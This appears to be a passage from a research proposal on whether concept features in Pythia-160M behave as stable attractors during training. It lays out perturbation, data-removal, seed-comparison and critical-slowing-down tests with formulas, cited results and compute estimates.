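where m₀ is the effect before any removal. Ordinary feature formation predicts an H near zero, as long as the model has time to adjust at each stage. An attractor predicts a positive H, because the concept survives at levels of data too low to create it.

Slow learning also produces a gap, so the researchers need to repeat the sweep at half the speed. In the one-state toy system, if h changes by 0.1 per unit of time, x lags by 0.025 in each direction, which produces a gap of 0.05. Halving the speed halves the gap to 0.025. In the two-state system, the gap between the upper and lower branches remains however slowly h changes. A control run should lose the same amount of unrelated text at each stage.

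The researchers should also change the feature slightly while the instrument text is absent, to check that it doesn't persist only because nothing is acting on it. In another version of the test, they could replace instrument names with random nouns, so that the data contradict the concept.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* has the closest result for a named structure. BERT models develop attention heads that link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The researchers added a penalty that suppressed these links from the start of training, then removed it at different times. When they removed it after 3,000 steps, the structure formed normally and the loss at step 100,000 was 1.75, compared with 1.77 without suppression. Longer suppression delayed and weakened the structure's usual sharp rise, until the rise no longer appeared. By then the models had learned another strategy,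 which began to emerge at around 6,000 steps.

All these models had the same data and the same loss function after the penalty ended, but they stayed different for at least 50,000 steps. This is good evidence that a model's training history can affect whether it develops a specific structure. The models that never developed the structure also predicted text worse, so they may have been on a long plateau, and nobody perturbed them to test this. The experiment also prevented a structure from forming, which differs from removing one that already exists.

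Results from other networks are mixed. *Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025) increased a penalty on large weights in small steps. Networks that started each step from the previous solution stayed accurate under stronger penalties than networks that started from scratch, so the outcome depended on training history (hysteresis). *Unsupervised neural-implicit laser absorption tomography for quantitative imaging of unsteady flames* (2025) found no hysteresis in networks that reconstruct flames from laser measurements. Networks that switched to a new penalty halfway through training soon followed the same path as networks that had used it from the start.

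Timing may explain some of these differences. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which temporarily corrupting the data early in training did permanent damage, while the damage from similar corruption later was reversible. According to Speck and Shepard, that work blurred the training images, which changed both their content and how hard they were to recognize. Researchers should therefore run the removal test from both an early and a late checkpoint.

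### Test 4: different seeds and data orders

Runs that start from different weights test the widest range of starting points. For every pair of runs, the researchers measure the distance between their instrument features and compare it with the distance between an instrument feature in one run and random features in the other:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{average distance between instrument features}}{\text{average distance between unrelated features}}$$

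If C is near 1, all the runs have much the same version of the concept, as we would expect if the data allow only one. If there were several attractors, the runs would fall into groups, with small distances within groups and large distances between them. We could then push one run from each group to test whether its version is stable.

The ten PolyPythias runs of Pythia-160M are public, so the first part of this test needs no new training. If the data allowed two equally likely versions, the chance that all ten runs would reach the same one would be only 0.2%. To separate the effect of the initial weights from that of the data order, researchers would have to train new models that pair each set of initial weights with each data order.

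Apparent groups could also come from disagreement between SAEs, so researchers should train several on each run. In the comparison of Pythia-70M seeds, McCann set numerical pass marks before the analysis. Doing the same would help here, because researchers who try enough measures and thresholds will always find some division into groups.

### Test 5: slower recovery near a transition

A system that is about to lose a stable state usually recovers from small pushes more and more slowly, an effect called critical slowing down. The recovery time τ is the time it takes the distance to shrink by a factor of e:

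$$D(t) = D(0)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

In the two-state toy system, τ is 0.5 when h is zero. It rises to 1.2 at h = −0.3 and to 5.3 at h = −0.38, just before the upper state disappears at −0.385. In the one-state system, τ is always 0.5. The researchers would therefore repeat the small push from test 1 at each stage of the data removal and see whether τ rises.

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, measured this in very small networks. They studied shortcuts, which are features that help prediction only under some training conditions, and added a penalty of strength λ to discourage them. In the simplest model, the final strength of a shortcut is

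$$|\beta| = \frac{\max\big(|a| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu + \lambda\gamma)},\; 0\big)}{m}$$

where a measures how well the shortcut predicts the answer, γ how much it varies between conditions, μ the weight decay and m the curvature of the loss. With their values (a = 0.5, γ = 1, μ = 0.2, m = 2.25), the strength is 0.13 without a penalty and 0.056 at λ = 0.5, and it reaches zero at λ = 1.05.

To measure τ, they displaced two copies of the trained network in opposite directions and followed half the difference between them. The recovery time grew in inverse proportion to the distance from the transition, both in this model and in a network with eight inputs and one hidden unit. With ordinary gradient descent at a learning rate η, the number of steps needed to remove 90% of a small push is

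$$N_{90} = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1 - \eta\kappa)}$$

where κ is the smallest curvature of the loss at that point. At their learning rate of 0.03, this is about 770 steps for a curvature of 0.1 and 7,700 for 0.01.

Recovery slows down even though the shortcut has only one stable strength at each value of λ. Slow recovery therefore indicates that a state is losing stability, but it doesn't show that another stable state exists. The way the feature disappears is more informative, because it fades smoothly to zero in the model studied by Wang and colleagues but drops suddenly in the two-state system. A different penalty in the same paper weakened the shortcut without slowing recovery, so a feature can also fade without this warning.

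Recovery may also stop being exponential near a transition. *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold* (2026) derives a case in which the distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. Reaching a distance of 0.01 then takes 100 times as long as reaching 0.1. Researchers should plot the whole recovery curve before reducing it to a single τ.

Other work on neural networks measures related kinds of slowing. *Force balance controls the relaxation time of the gradient descent algorithm* (Hwang and Ikeda, 2019) found that gradient descent in a single-layer network took much longer to settle when the network was close to the point where it could no longer satisfy all its constraints. *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks* (2024) reports longer training times as networks approached the smallest width that could learn a set of chorales perfectly, though this relies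 on extrapolation. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) found slowing in the text generated by partly trained models, but text generation is a different dynamical system from training.

Several studies look for warning signs of grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and learns to generalize only much later. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) calls its data consistent with critical slowing down, but its measure explained only about half of the variation in the time left before generalization. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), a measure of the loss landscape rose before generalization in all 11 runs where the researchers could detect its onset. Neither result measures how a network recovers after being disturbed.

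Researchers could also look for warning signs without perturbing the model. *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) lists the usual signs, including larger fluctuations and more similarity between successive measurements. But in training, fluctuations also change with the learning rate and the data. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) says that warning signals need baselines and false-alarm rates, and reports that one of its own signals failed when tested again. Test 5 therefore also requires measuring τ at stages where nothing is about to change.

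### What the tests would cost on Pythia-160M

Each Pythia training step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, so a branch of 1,000 steps uses 2.1 billion. Training takes about six operations per weight per token: a multiplication and an addition when the model makes its prediction, and twice as many to compute the gradient. Pythia-160M has 162 million weights, which gives

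$$6 \times (1.62 \times 10^8) \times (2.1 \times 10^9) \approx 2 \times 10^{18}$$

operations per branch. This count includes the table of starting vectors for tokens, which the model only looks up, and it leaves out the comparisons between tokens inside the attention blocks. In a model of this size the two errors almost cancel.

A thousand steps should be enough for a first attempt. That is almost nine times the 113 steps that Zhang and colleagues measured for overall performance to recover, though a single feature may take longer. If τ is 400 steps, about 8% of the push remains after 1,000.

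| Part | Branches | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Tests 1 and 2: 8 twins, plus 8 branches at each of 5 push sizes for the concept, a control concept and a random direction | 128 | 2.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Test 3: 8 stages at full speed and again at half speed, each with a control run, for 2 data orders | 96 | 2.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Test 4: a twin and a pushed branch from each of the 10 public runs | 20 | 0.4 × 10²⁰ |
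| Test 5: 4 twins and 4 pushed branches at each of 4 levels of instrument text | 32 | 0.7 × 10²⁰ |
| Total | 276 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |

The half-speed stages count as two branches each because they last 2,000 steps. The whole set takes about as much computing as training Pythia-160M from scratch twice. Speck and Shepard's runs were nearly the same size as one branch (about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations) and took 9.8 hours each. At that speed, the 276 branches would take roughly 3,000 hours on one machine, or 12 to 13 days on ten. Training an SAE on 500 million tokens adds about a tenth of the computing needed for one branch.

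Researchers could start with only the smallest push, which needs 32 branches. If the concept doesn't return even then, there is little point in running the rest. Before running anything, they should write down their main measure and their threshold for a return, as Speck and Shepard did for their main comparison.

### Which tests exist for named features

Published work covers the five tests unevenly. Lo and colleagues ran a rough version of test 1 on place names, without a twin. For test 2, Kwok and colleagues varied the size of the push but measured whole networks. No one seems to have published a version for a named feature.

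*Sudden Drops in the Loss* comes closest to test 3 in a language model, but it used a penalty instead of removing data. The speech recognition study that switched from German to French and back to German did remove and restore data, but for a whole language. Test 4 has the most evidence because van der Wal and colleagues compared probes across the PolyPythias runs, though they didn't look for groups of runs with different versions of a concept. For test 5, Wang and colleagues studied shortcuts in their networks, which are features with a known meaning, but nobody seems to have run the test on a named feature of a language model.

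The table shows how to interpret a full set of results. Tests 2 and 3 matter most because ordinary feature formation and a conceptual attractor would produce different results on them.

| Test | Ordinary feature formation | Conceptual attractor | Nothing acts on the feature | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Small push | Returns | Returns | Stays where the push left it | Moves further away, at first slowly |
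| 2. Larger pushes | Returns, perhaps more slowly | Some branches settle in another stable state | Stays where the push left it | Leaves sooner |
| 3. Data removed and restored | Any gap shrinks in a slower sweep | A gap remains in a slower sweep | Survives the removal, but a push is permanent | Eventually changes even with constant data |
| 4. Other seeds | One version | Several versions, each stable | Versions may differ, but none recovers from a push | Runs leave at different times |
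| 5. Recovery as data shrink | Steady, or slower before a gradual fade | Slower before a sudden loss | No recovery at any level | No recovery at any level |
| Run on a named feature? | Test 1: roughly | Test 2: apparently not | Test 3: in part; test 4: in part | Test 5: only in toy networks |
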